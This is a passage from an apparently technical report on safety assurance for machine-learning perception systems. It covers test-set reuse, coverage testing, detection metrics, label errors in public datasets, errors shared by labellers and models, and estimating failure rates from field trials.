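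If a team repeatedly uses a test set to choose between versions of the detector, the test set becomes tuning data and its score overstates the chosen version's performance, even if no test image enters the training data. Suppose a team has a dozen versions, all with a true miss rate of 5%, and picks the one that does best on the test set. If their errors are independent, the chosen version's measured miss rate will average about 4.3% on a test set of 2,440 people and about 2.7% on one of 200. The bias is smaller if the versions tend to miss the same people, and larger if the team tries more versions.

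Engineers can also spoil a test set without choosing between versions. If they look at the people the detector missed and collect similar training images, the next test score will improve more than performance on the road does. The failures are useful to learn from, but the team then needs fresh test data to measure the improvement.

Good records help an assessor detect this. Jöckel and colleagues have built pyAC, a tool that lets data scientists prepare evidence for a safety case in Jupyter notebooks, which combine text with runnable code. A claim about the test data links to quality measures, and each measure links to a "blueprint", a notebook with step-by-step instructions for carrying it out. When a team runs a blueprint, the notebook records the model and data versions and a written conclusion, and the team can export it for an external assessor.

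Jöckel and colleagues' example deals with wrong labels on traffic-sign images. An algorithm in the notebook flags labels that are probably wrong, and a person checks them and corrects them if necessary. The example demonstrates the workflow but does not measure how many errors it finds, so it supports a claim that the team looked for wrong labels more than a claim that few remain. The version records could also help track reuse of the test set if a team recorded every time a model was tested on it, including the failed attempts.

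### Rare cases inside an average

Even with independent trials and fresh images, a detector with a low overall failure rate can still miss every child who steps out from between parked cars. Reporting the results for these children separately would reveal the fault, but a good result would provide little confidence. If the test set contains 20 such children and the detector finds them all, the zero-failure formula supports only the claim that the probability of missing such a child is below about 14%.

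A test set can include every group of inputs and still mislead if it contains them in the wrong proportions. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, defines a model as acceptably safe if it meets its safety guarantees with at least a required probability on the inputs that satisfy the stated assumptions. This definition weights each input by its probability in use, but a team measures the number of failures divided by the number of test inputs. Burton points out that the measured rate can stand in for the probability of failure on demand only if all inputs are assumed to be equally likely.

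For example, suppose the detector misses 2% of people by day and 12% by night. On a test set with 10% night images, its miss rate is 3%. If 40% of the pedestrians the car meets are out at night, the rate on the road is 6%. A team that knows the night share in the test set and on the road can correct for this by reweighting the results. It can't correct for conditions that nobody recorded, and Burton doubts that anyone can fully describe the distribution of inputs for something as complex as driving.

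Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, concentrate on finding the failures instead. They adopt the software-testing idea that a good test case can reveal a defect. Their process starts with a measure of data quality, such as whether the test set covers enough combinations of conditions. If the test set falls short, the team adds images and checks whether the model's score drops. A drop means the new images contain situations the model handles badly. The team then repeats the process with another measure, such as one based on noise or on which parts of the network the test images activate.

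These coverage measures make the task manageable by requiring only combinations of a few conditions. The road-sign classifier has 16,856 combinations of sign, time, weather and obstruction, but only 1,107 pairs of conditions to cover. A test set could include every pair and still lack a half-hidden stop sign in fog at dusk.

Sahu and Carlan tried the process on a stop-sign recogniser and on a model that picks out railway tracks, and both scores fell. This is good evidence that the original test sets under-represented difficult situations. The lower scores cannot be used to estimate the failure rate in use, because the new test sets are weighted towards difficult cases.

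### What a test set contributes to a safety case

*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) sets out what must be true for a test result to support a performance claim. A team runs the model on a sample and compares the result with a target, such as a 99% pass rate. The result supports the claim only if reaching the target on the sample implies that the model meets its guarantees with the required probability across all inputs that satisfy the assumptions. The paper breaks this implication into four questions and answers each in words, with no score or ranking.

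| Question about the evidence | Assessment of an ordinary test set by Burton and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Can it discover faults? | It gives an overall picture of performance but can miss systematic faults, and it is poorly suited to finding sensitivity to small changes in the input |
| Is the measurement relevant? | Failures directly indicate weaknesses on realistic inputs, but the team must still deal with differences between the place where it collected the data and the place of use |
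| Is the sample representative? | It probably shares the biases of the training data, and even a representative sample may lack critical rare cases |
| Can the team extrapolate from it? | The size and distribution of the dataset limit the performance that a team can claim, and the results do not focus on particular causes of failure |

Relevance is the most favourable entry because a missed pedestrian in a realistic image is an observed failure, not just a reason to expect one.

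To illustrate a systematic fault, Burton and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect pedestrians and looked for internal features that respond to the lower half of the body. They then masked the lower half of every detected person in 383 images from Munich. Ten such features were active in 80–85% of cases in the original images, but in only 5–25% with the legs masked. They conclude that an ordinary test set may not reveal that a network relies too heavily on legs, which would be dangerous when a pushchair or a parked car hides them.

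The experiment supports the worry but doesn't establish the fault. The team chose these features because they respond to the lower body, so a drop was expected, and other features might still detect the person. Comparing the miss rate for people whose legs are visible with the rate for people whose legs are hidden would show whether the fault is real. That would be a test-data argument, and the team would have used the internal features to choose the comparison.

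Burton turns this use of causes into a general account, in which a cause such as a gap in the training data leaves a weakness in the trained model. A particular input, perhaps a person behind a pushchair, triggers the weakness and produces a wrong output. Later processing may catch the error, for instance by comparing the camera data with radar data. If it doesn't, the car may do something unsafe.

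An ordinary test counts wrong outputs, which lie in the middle of this chain. Burton thinks that such counts will usually not be enough by themselves. He wants a team to add evidence about specific weaknesses, safeguards that operate while the car drives, and measures taken during design. Evidence on how errors cluster is especially useful for judging a score, because later processing can filter out scattered misses much more easily than consecutive ones. However much evidence the team collects, it must still infer road performance from test results, and Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" that the team should make as small as possible.

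### Mean average precision and failures per encounter

Developers often report a benchmark score that is even less like a failure rate. For object detectors, this is usually mean average precision. To calculate it, an evaluator first decides which predicted boxes are correct. The evaluator divides the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area they cover. A prediction counts as correct if this ratio, called the intersection over union, exceeds a threshold such as 0.5.

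The evaluator then varies the minimum confidence score at which the detector reports an object. A lower cut-off usually raises recall but reduces precision, the share of reported objects that are real. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. On COCO, a public collection of everyday images, the evaluator averages this value over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and over object types.

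The best detector that Bloomfield and colleagues found on the COCO website in 2021 scored 0.588. The score combines missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes at many settings, so it doesn't mean that the detector missed 41% of objects. A car uses one setting, and Bloomfield and colleagues consider precision and recall at that setting more relevant to a safety case than the average over all of them. The way the score penalizes inaccurate boxes also has little to do with harm. A box that is 41% too large in both dimensions has about the same overlap score as a box of the right size displaced by 18% in both. The large box might make the car brake unnecessarily, while the displaced one could show a pedestrian who is in the road as being on the pavement.

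Recall at the car's own setting is a better measure, but it doesn't give the probability of failure per encounter because, like the accuracy figure of 0.93, it doesn't show whether the misses are scattered or always fall on the same people. If recall is 80% per frame and the car has ten frames in which to notice someone, the chance of missing that person in all ten is about 1 in 10 million (0.2¹⁰) if the misses are independent, and 1 in 5 if they always fall on the same people. Mean average precision could be the same in both cases.

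Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the gap with examples of claims that their available evidence might support, though they describe these claims as rather speculative. They derive only a claim about speed from a mean average precision of at least 0.5 on COCO at 20 frames per second, because they think a general dataset is unlikely to support claims about the quality of a sensor's predictions in a particular application. They derive two claims from a recall of 0.87 on traffic-light images: that the detector correctly identifies lights in 87% of images containing them, and that the test lights represent those in the operating environment. The first of these changes the unit from lights to images, because recall is measured per light and an image may contain several.

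Bloomfield and colleagues also claim that a tracking system identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least one second, which comes closer to describing an encounter with a pedestrian. Their evidence is that a tracker followed 41% of pedestrians and lost 19% over 20 consecutive frames, so the 80% seems to include everyone the tracker did not lose. Under a stricter definition, the same results could support a claim of only 41%. They note that whether one second is soon enough depends on the car's speed.

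They also suggest claiming, with 60% confidence, that a system correctly identifies 95% of the traffic lights in the city of Vitoria. Stating the place and the confidence is good practice, but 60% is a low standard. By the zero-failure formula, with 0.40 in place of 0.05, 18 lights without a miss would be enough, compared with 59 for 95% confidence.

The example claim closest to preventing harm is that the system detects all red lights from farther away than the car's stopping distance. In the supporting test, the system detected every red light in the data within 1.6 seconds, at a distance of at least 80 metres. The test measures the right thing, but no finite test can show that the system detects all red lights. If the data had contained 100 independent red lights, the result would have supported a claim that the system misses fewer than about 3% of red lights.

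## Ground truth: how labels are made and how often they are wrong

A test counts the cases in which the model's output differs from the label. This count measures failures only if the labels match the ground truth, meaning what is actually true. Many machine-learning papers call the labels themselves "ground truth", which makes the difference easy to forget. Wrong labels can make a detector look worse than it is, or much better if it repeats the labellers' mistakes.

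### Recorded wrongly, never observed, or never defined

The simplest kind of labelling error is a slip, such as when a labeller misses a pedestrian standing in plain view at the kerb. The image contains enough information to label her correctly, so a second look at it would fix the error.

In other cases the truth exists but nobody has observed it. A shadow on a mammogram either is cancer or isn't, but without a biopsy the radiologist's label is an opinion. The same is true of a label on a dozen pixels that could be a distant person or a post. Asking more people to look at those pixels yields more opinions, and only another observation, such as a later frame, can show which it is.

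Sometimes the category itself is unclear. KITTI, a widely used dataset of German road scenes, has separate classes for pedestrians, seated people and cyclists. Two labellers can agree that a woman has one foot on a scooter and still disagree about her class. Somebody has to decide what "pedestrian" means, because no observation will settle the disagreement. In a safety case, that decision should follow from what the car must do when it meets her.

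In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) distinguish annotation uncertainty, which comes from an unreliable labelling process, from inherent uncertainty, which comes from limited information and includes unclear categories. They warn that disagreement between labellers doesn't show which kind is present. They discussed the least certain cases in a set of skin photographs with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and little of it to mistakes. The exercise was small and informal, but it suggests that improving the photographs would help more than finding better labellers.

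### Ways of making a label

The cheapest careful method is to have one qualified person label each case. The labels then contain that person's mistakes and habits, and nobody else checks for them. For example, *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) cites research which found that the first reading of a mammogram misses up to 12% of breast cancers in the United States.

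Using several labellers takes more work. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, measured the labour needed to relabel the pedestrians in KITTI. When three people in turn drew boxes round anyone not yet marked, each box took 44 seconds on average. Adding a second procedure, in which people placed points and then drew boxes round them, raised the number of boxes from 2,833 to 3,078 and the combined time to 104 seconds per box. Deciding whether each box contained a pedestrian took another 125 seconds and about 48 answers. The labellers answered two questions, whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, which helps to separate doubt about the image from doubt about the category.

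Majority voting removes errors only if the labellers make different ones. Suppose each labeller is wrong about 10% of images. If their errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong about 2.8% of the time. If half of each labeller's errors fall on the same images, perhaps because a van hides most of the person, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time. Adding more labellers cannot bring this below 5%.

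Adjudication, in which experts review or discuss a label before accepting it, can make their errors less independent. For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), 17 specialist radiologists checked labels that a language model had extracted from X-ray reports. Three of them reviewed each study without seeing one another's answers, but all three saw the same suggested labels and were told to choose "Agree Mostly" if the suggestions were plausible. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if each had made a diagnosis from scratch.

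*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers people gave with and without a suggested class. Suggestions clearly swayed people labelling Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) and the kitchen objects in COCO, but had little or no effect on KITTI. A statistical correction reduced the bias by up to about half.

Many medical datasets take their labels from reports that doctors wrote for another purpose. This makes large datasets cheap to label, but a report may leave out something that the image shows. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) describes an audit in which radiologists reread chest X-rays and compared their findings with the labels in the data repository. For enlarged hearts, the audit separates cases in which the doctor wrote that the heart was not enlarged from cases in which the doctor listed other abnormalities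 but didn't mention enlargement. A program that extracts labels from reports would get the second group wrong even if it read every report perfectly.

A better instrument can replace opinion with observation, as a biopsy does for a suspicious shadow. But biopsies are expensive, and doctors mostly use them on patients who already look ill. Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have cancer and radiologists send 80 of them for a biopsy. If a team leaves out the women without a biopsy, or counts them as healthy, a model that finds the same 80 cancers will appear to have found 100% of them, even though it missed 20. For the pedestrian detector, the better instrument might be lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and works in the dark. But if the lidar is on the same car as the camera, a parked van can hide a child from both.

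A later outcome can also supply the label. A hospital manager interviewed by Lebovitz and colleagues pointed out that it takes at least a year to discover which negative breast-cancer results were wrong. Some patients never return, so nobody learns whether they recovered because of the diagnosis, recovered in spite of it, or got worse. On the road, the outcome is known within seconds, because the car gets close enough to show whether the dozen pixels were a person or a post. If a person turns a corner before the car gets that close, the label remains doubtful.

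In simulation, the team knows the correct labels because it built the scene, as in Herd and Heinemann's simulated roadworks. Labelling costs almost nothing once the simulator exists, and every position is exact. But the simulator also records people who are fully hidden behind a wall, so the team must still decide how much of a person has to be visible before missing them counts as an error. Exact labels also don't ensure that simulated people look realistic.

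Finally, a team can run partial checks that don't require the full answer. A mirrored image should contain as many people as the original, and a person shouldn't vanish for a single frame. *CROWD* (2026), a dataset of dashcam footage from around the world, includes such a check on its object tracks. A reviewer watches up to three five-second clips of a track and judges whether the box stays on the same object throughout. This is much quicker than drawing boxes, but it can't reveal a person who never had a track. To find such people, a reviewer has to search whole frames for objects without boxes, which the dataset's makers also did in a separate audit. Consistency checks also can't reveal that a detector never responds to wheelchair users, because it misses them in every frame and in both the original and mirrored images.

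### Errors in public image datasets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the best-known survey of wrong test labels, examined ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example (in the two largest datasets, only a random sample of them). The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers endorsed it. About half the flagged labels were wrong by this standard. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 10.1% for QuickDraw's hasty sketches.

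In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or about 6%. They agreed on a single better label for only 1,428 of them. In most of the others, both candidate labels applied, neither did, or the workers reached no majority. Many of the errors therefore arose because the image didn't fit ImageNet's rule of one label per image, rather than because a labeler slipped.

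Northcutt and colleagues then asked experts to check both flagged and unflagged ImageNet images. The experts spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with the crowd workers' five, and judged 16% of the unflagged labels to be wrong. Since the algorithm had left 89% of the images unflagged, these errors add about 14 percentage points to the error rate, bringing it close to 20%. The algorithm had missed about two-thirds of all the errors, but more than half of those it missed were in images to which two labels applied, so the 20% overstates the share of images with a plainly false label.

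More recent audits of driving data find that most labelling errors are missed objects. In the 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues had crowd workers relabel KITTI, COCO, Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes. Experts then searched a sample of images from each dataset for objects without a box. The original labels had missed 11.1% of the visible objects in Cityscapes and 41.5% of those in KITTI. The KITTI figure is high partly because it includes regions that the dataset's makers had marked as "don't care". Wrong classes were much rarer, at 0.1% of the original number of labels in Cityscapes and 2.6% in KITTI.

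The result depends heavily on which objects are counted. Over the whole of KITTI, the missing boxes amounted to 57.4% of the original number of labels. When only objects at least 40 pixels tall and clear to at least 80% of the voters were counted, the figure fell to 2.4%. The lower figure is a poor basis for a safety case because it leaves out people whom the car must detect under the AMLAS requirement. With a focal length of about 720 pixels, roughly that of KITTI's camera, an adult 1.7 metres tall is only about 24 pixels high at 50 metres.

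The 2025 study by Penquitt and colleagues found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed. Several of its authors work for Quality Match, a labelling company that stands to gain from such findings, but the team planned to publish the corrected labels, which would let others check them.

In both the ImageNet study and the 2026 driving study, correcting the labels left the ranking of models largely unchanged, which is reassuring for a researcher who wants to know which model is best. But a safety case needs the failure rate itself, and in the 2026 study measured performance did change with the labels.

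### Hospital tools that agreed with the wrong labels

Lebovitz and colleagues followed managers in the radiology department of a large American hospital for 11 months in 2019 as they evaluated five AI tools. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings and conducted 22 interviews. All five tools had high reported accuracy, usually given as an AUC, the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The bone-age tool had a reported AUC of 0.989. When the hospital tested the tools on its own cases, none met expectations.

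| Tool | Labels behind the reported accuracy | Labels in the hospital's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Estimating bone age | Average of three children's radiologists | Average of two children's radiologists |
| Finding cancer in mammograms | Biopsies within 120 days | One radiologist's judgement, with pathology or three-month follow-up where available |
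| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
| Classifying breast ultrasound | Pathology, or a physician's diagnosis after a year | Pathology, three-month follow-up or, in most cases, one radiologist's judgement |

All three kinds of label failure appear in the study. The managers examined one of their own tumour outlines and found patchy areas in the core that they thought were wrong. The radiologists who labelled mammograms for a comparison with the AI had not looked at each patient's earlier images, as they always would in practice. The hospital's specialists used several standards for outlining a tumour, which gave different but equally acceptable results. For the chest tool, the managers also changed the label for enlarged hearts from "abnormal" to "normal" because they didn't want those cases moved up the queue.

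The hospital's own labels were also mostly opinions, so the study doesn't quite establish that the tools were bad and their reported scores misleading. The mammogram tool had been scored against biopsies, which are better evidence than one radiologist's judgement, so some of its apparent errors may have been the radiologist's. The study does show that a score measures agreement with a particular set of labellers, and that even well-qualified labellers elsewhere may disagree with them. The managers took three of the five tools further for reasons other than proven accuracy. For tumour outlines, one manager thought the existing method was so poor that almost anything would be an improvement.

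### Independent errors and shared errors

Suppose each test image either contains a person or doesn't. The detector is wrong with probability r and the label is wrong with probability e, independently of each other. The test records an error when exactly one of them is wrong:

measured error = r(1 − e) + e(1 − r)

If a detector's true error is 1% and the label error is 3%, the measured error is 0.97% + 2.97% = 3.94%. This is almost four times the true error, and about three-quarters of it comes from wrong labels.

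A team that knows e can reverse the calculation:

r = (measured error − e) / (1 − 2e)

But the answer is very sensitive to e, the label error rate. The formula gives a true error of 1.5% if the team believes e is 2.5%, but 0.5% if it believes e is 3.5%. To estimate a label error rate of about 3% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, the team would have to check about 4,500 labels against something more reliable. Independent label errors usually make the model look worse than it is, which is safer than making it look better.

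Errors shared by the labellers and the detector mislead in the other direction, making the detector look better than it is. Suppose 10,000 pedestrians appear in the test images and the labellers miss 200 of them. The detector misses the same 200 and another 100. It therefore misses 100 of the 9,800 labelled pedestrians, and the measured miss rate is about 1.0%. The true rate is 300 in 10,000, or 3%. The usual 95% confidence interval for the measured rate runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%, and a larger test set with the same rate of shared errors would narrow it around the wrong value.

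One formula covers both examples. If s is the probability that the detector and the label are both wrong about the same case, then

measured error = r + e − 2s

because such a case drops out of both counts. Independent errors give s = r × e, which is tiny. In the pedestrian example r is 3%, e is 2% and s is 2%, so the measured error is 1%. The measured error is lower than the true error whenever s is more than half of e. In other words, the test flatters any detector that repeats more than half of the labellers' mistakes.

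The test also penalises a detector that doesn't repeat the labelling errors. A second detector might find the 200 unlabelled people and miss only the other 100, giving it a true miss rate of 1%, a third of the first detector's. On the test, both would have the same miss rate, but the second would also appear to raise 200 false alarms. A team choosing by test score would therefore pick the first detector, even though it is more dangerous. If the team instead retrained the second detector to remove its apparent false alarms, that detector would learn to ignore people.

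Detectors and labellers can make the same errors for several reasons. Both work from the same images, and a person in deep shadow is hard for either to detect. If the labellers also labelled the training data under the same rules, the detector has learned from their omissions. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of chest X-ray data, warns that models can learn to reproduce a dataset's mistakes instead of recognising disease. When labellers start from a model's suggestions, some of the model's errors end up in the labels.

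Northcutt and colleagues offer evidence that some models copy such errors more than others. They compared 34 models only on ImageNet images whose labels the crowd had corrected. NASNet, a large model, ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. The small model ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn the labellers' systematic errors more closely. But part of the reversal may come from how the researchers chose the images. They included an image only if the crowd accepted the label that the search algorithm had proposed, and the algorithm used predictions from ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

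### Scoring against a range of expert opinions

When experts disagree, most teams take a majority vote or an average and treat the result as the truth. One case from the skin-photograph study shows how much disagreement this can hide. Six dermatologists each listed the conditions they thought possible, in order of likelihood, and the model had to choose from 419 conditions. The usual way to combine such lists gives a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second, a third of a point for each third, and so on. If tied conditions each get full points, haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, scores 3.5, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer, scores 3.33. The label becomes "haemangioma", and a model that answers "melanoma" is marked wrong.

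Stutz and colleagues replace the single label with a distribution. They infer from the experts' lists how plausible each condition is, and because six opinions leave this uncertain, they draw 1,000 possible sets of plausibilities for each case. The certainty of a label is the share of draws in which it is the most plausible condition. A model allowed to name three conditions is scored by the share of draws in which the most plausible condition is among its three. In the haemangioma case, one model scored 0.7 and another scored 1, because only the second had named both haemangioma and melanoma.

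In at least a quarter of the cases, the leading condition was significantly uncertain. A model's accuracy on the whole test set varied by up to four percentage points depending on the draw. Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but many cases still had no clear risk level. A claim in a safety case such as "the model finds 95% of high-risk cases" depends on knowing which cases are high-risk.

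The method has a setting for how much to trust the experts. The data can't determine the right value, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of values, which is more honest than the usual practice of trusting the experts completely. They also assume that the experts' opinions are independent once the plausibilities are fixed. If all six dermatologists had the same training and make the same mistake, the method will assign high certainty to a wrong answer, and adding more dermatologists who make that mistake will increase the certainty.

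Disagreement among experts also limits how well a test can measure skill. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the answers are uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. Suppose a case has two possible answers and experts split evenly between them. Whichever answer becomes the label, another expert will match it half the time, and so will a coin flip. If experts split 80 to 20 and the majority answer is the label, an expert will match it 80% of the time and a coin flip 50%. A poor model can therefore score as well as a specialist on a test set full of evenly split cases.

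A fairer comparison leaves one expert out and scores both that expert and the model against the others. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses this design on SCIN, a public collection of photographs that people took of their own skin. Requiring three usable opinions per case removes most of the data. Of 716 cases, all three dermatologists considered the images good enough to judge in only 318, and the researchers could separate the three sets of diagnoses in only 78. The dermatologists were less confident and agreed less on these 78 cases than on the 240 dropped at the last step. The comparison is fair to the model on the 78 cases, but it provides little evidence about the many photographs that at least one dermatologist thought impossible to judge, and it cannot reveal an error that all three made.

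### Agreement statistics, relabelling and confident learning

Teams often report agreement between labellers as evidence that the labels are good. Simple percentages are misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, so statisticians use Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each labeller kept their own proportion of each answer but assigned the answers at random. Suppose two labellers examine 1,000 image patches. Both mark a person in the same 90 patches, each marks a person in 10 patches that the other leaves empty, and both leave the remaining 890 empty. They agree on 98% of the patches and would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is 0.89. On a conventional scale, anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect".

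Suppose another 50 patches contain people in deep shadow, whom both labellers overlooked. Those patches are among the 890, so kappa is still 0.89. If everyone whom either labeller marked was real, there are 160 people, and each labeller missed 60 of them. Kappa measures how consistent labellers are with each other, so it counts shared omissions as agreement. It also depends on how many patches contain people. If each labeller had marked only 15 patches, with five in common, they would still agree on 98% of patches, but kappa would be 0.32. Stutz and colleagues note that kappa works only when each labeller gives a single answer, so it can't handle ranked lists of diagnoses.

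Kappa is more useful for deciding where to look for errors. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), which examined labels for a large set of chest CT scans, radiologists reviewed a sample of disputed cases for each type of abnormality whose kappa was 0.80 or below. They also checked 100 randomly chosen reports for all 18 types of abnormality. The random sample matters because a review of disputed cases can't find errors on which everyone agrees. It is still small for rare conditions, since an abnormality present in 2% of patients would appear in about two of the 100 reports. The radiologists judged the labels against the report, not the scan, so they couldn't find anything that the report's author had missed.

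Confident learning, the method behind the 2021 survey, automates the search for suspicious labels. The team trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest, so that no prediction comes from a model trained on that label. The algorithm compares the predictions with the given labels to estimate how often labellers confuse each pair of classes, and from this how many labels are wrong. It then flags that number of examples, beginning with those where the model's confidence in the given label falls furthest below its confidence in another.

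The calculation assumes that labelling errors depend only on the true class, which Northcutt and colleagues consider reasonable because labellers are more likely to call a tiger a cheetah than a CD player. The assumption is a poor one for pedestrians, because labellers miss them mainly when something hides them. The method also flags a label only when the model's prediction differs from it, so it can't find the 200 people whom both the labellers and the detector missed. In the 2025 KITTI study, Penquitt and colleagues tried three related methods for finding errors in object labels, and even the best missed up to 66% of the errors. Their later study found that methods that do well on artificial errors perform poorly on real ones.

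Flagged labels still need people to check them. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) had several dermatologists confirm an algorithm's suggestions for six sets of skin images, with a rule for when to stop. Such a rule saves expert time but leaves in errors that the algorithm ranks as unlikely. Checking can also make a dataset worse, for example if 3% of its labels are wrong and a hurried reviewer relabels everything with a 5% error rate. Northcutt and colleagues found that corrections were sometimes wrong even when all five crowd workers agreed on them.

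In the notebook example by Jöckel and colleagues, confident learning supports a claim that the remaining risk from wrong labels is as low as reasonably practicable, a standard safety engineers use when they can't eliminate a risk. This claim doesn't include a figure for label error that could be used in the formula for measured error. The same framework therefore treats finding weak points in the data and estimating how many remain as separate tasks.

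Asking more people to vote doesn't fix omissions either. In the 2026 relabelling study by Penquitt and colleagues, at least 11 people judged the class of every box, and the researchers kept the votes as a distribution, but people voted only on objects that somebody had already marked. When experts searched the images afterwards, they found that the new labels still lacked 3.8% of the objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% of those in KITTI. Only one expert searched each image, so these figures leave out any objects that expert overlooked.

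To find shared errors, a team needs labels from a source that fails for different reasons. For the pedestrian detector, it could randomly sample 500 people whom the car passed at close range, then check whether the detector had found each of them in the earlier frames recorded from 50 metres away. If the true miss rate is 3%, the team should expect about 15 misses, which gives an interval of roughly 1.8% to 4.9%. This wide interval still excludes the 1.0% miss rate measured on 9,800 labelled pedestrians. The sample would leave out anyone who turned away before the car came close, so the team would need another source, such as a camera at the crossing, to count them.

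## Validation data: arguments from the conditions of use

Those 500 pedestrians come from the car's own journeys, so they are validation data. Such data supports the argument that the system did what was needed in the real environment, or in a faithful trial of it, and is therefore fit for that use.

An argument from validation data depends less on each label than an argument from test data does. A test on 30,000 images can support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 only if almost every label is right, whereas a car can drive for months without anyone labelling a single frame. The argument depends instead on the description of the trial. The conditions must match those of future use, somebody must have noticed the failures, and the system must not have changed since. A mistake about any of these can undermine the whole record. For example, a year of uneventful driving in Phoenix is no evidence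 about how the car drives in snow, even if the logs are accurate.

### Recognising a failure without a label

Accidents are the clearest sign of failure, but a trial should produce very few of them. Interventions by the safety driver are more common and harder to interpret. Suppose the driver brakes because a child is standing near the kerb and the car hasn't slowed. The log records the intervention, but nobody can know whether the car would have stopped. Engineers can replay the scene in a simulator without the driver's action, but they have to guess what the child would have done next.

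The number of interventions also depends on the driver. A driver who comes to trust the car may intervene later and less often, which would make the car appear to have improved. Bloomfield and colleagues cite research that applies reliability growth models to records of interventions. These models describe how failures become rarer as engineers remove faults. When applied to interventions, they describe the car's failures only if the rate of interventions closely tracks the rate of failures.

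Disagreement between sensors is easier to collect. If the lidar finds an object the height of a person and the camera model reports nothing, the recorder can save the clip automatically, but it saves nothing if both sensors miss the person. Somebody still has to decide which sensor was wrong, though this often becomes clear once the car gets closer.

People can also review a sample of the recordings. Suppose a trial yields 100,500 clips of crossings, and sensor disagreement flags 500 of them. Reviewers watch all 500 and find 50 missed pedestrians. They also watch 1,000 of the other 100,000, chosen at random, and find two more. Each of these represents 100 clips, so the estimate is 50 + 200 = 250 missed pedestrians, five times the number found in the flagged clips. The 95% interval is wide, from about 75 to 770, because most of the estimate is based on two clips.

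### Failures that nobody notices

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which covers civil nuclear plants, grades the failures of a learned component by how easily monitors or people would detect them. Plausible but wrong outputs are the hardest to detect and may go unnoticed until they start to harm other plant systems. For a component with a minor effect on safety functions, Adelard rates the risk as low if its failures are detectable and medium if they are not.

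Silent failures always make a trial look better than it was. If people notice only a fraction d of the failures, the recorded failure rate is d times the true one. For a trial with no recorded failures in n encounters, the 95% bound of 3/n becomes

p ≤ 3 / (d × n)

With 30,000 encounters, the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 if the team would notice every failure, but 1 in 2,000 if it would notice only one in five.

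The team therefore needs to estimate d, which it can do by comparing two separate ways of noticing failures. Suppose the safety driver notes 40 missed pedestrians and the lidar flags 50, with 20 on both lists. The driver noticed 20 of the lidar's 50, or 40%. If the driver noticed 40% of all missed pedestrians, there were 40 / 0.4 = 100 of them. The two lists together contain 70, so about 30 went unnoticed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

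The calculation assumes that the driver and the lidar detect failures independently. If another 100 pedestrians were invisible to both, the three counts would not change, and the estimate would still be 100. Reviewing a random sample of clips doesn't require this assumption, though a reviewer can find only people who appear in the recording.

### Operational profiles and local robustness

Even a complete list of failures reflects only the mix of situations in the trial. To predict failures in use, a team needs the operational profile, which for a learned model is a probability distribution over every possible input. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine this profile with measurements of local robustness, which is how consistently a model gives the same answer when an input changes slightly.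 They aim to estimate the probability that the model misclassifies a random input drawn at the frequencies of actual use.

They first divide the inputs into cells small enough for every input in a cell to have the same right answer. If inputs of different classes always lie at least a distance 2r apart, anything within r of a correctly labelled image shares its label. They then estimate from operational data how likely use is to fall in each cell. Next they generate altered inputs inside the cell and measure the share that the model gets wrong. The overall estimate is a weighted sum:

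probability of misclassification = Σ (probability of the cell in use × share of the cell that the model gets wrong)

Suppose the model makes no errors in the cells that account for 98% of use, gets 5% of altered inputs wrong in cells that account for 1.9%, and gets 60% wrong in cells that account for the last 0.1%. The estimated error rate is (0.019 × 0.05) + (0.001 × 0.6) = 0.00155, or about 1.6 errors per 1,000 inputs. An ordinary test with one image from each cell might have found no errors, if the model happened to get those images right.

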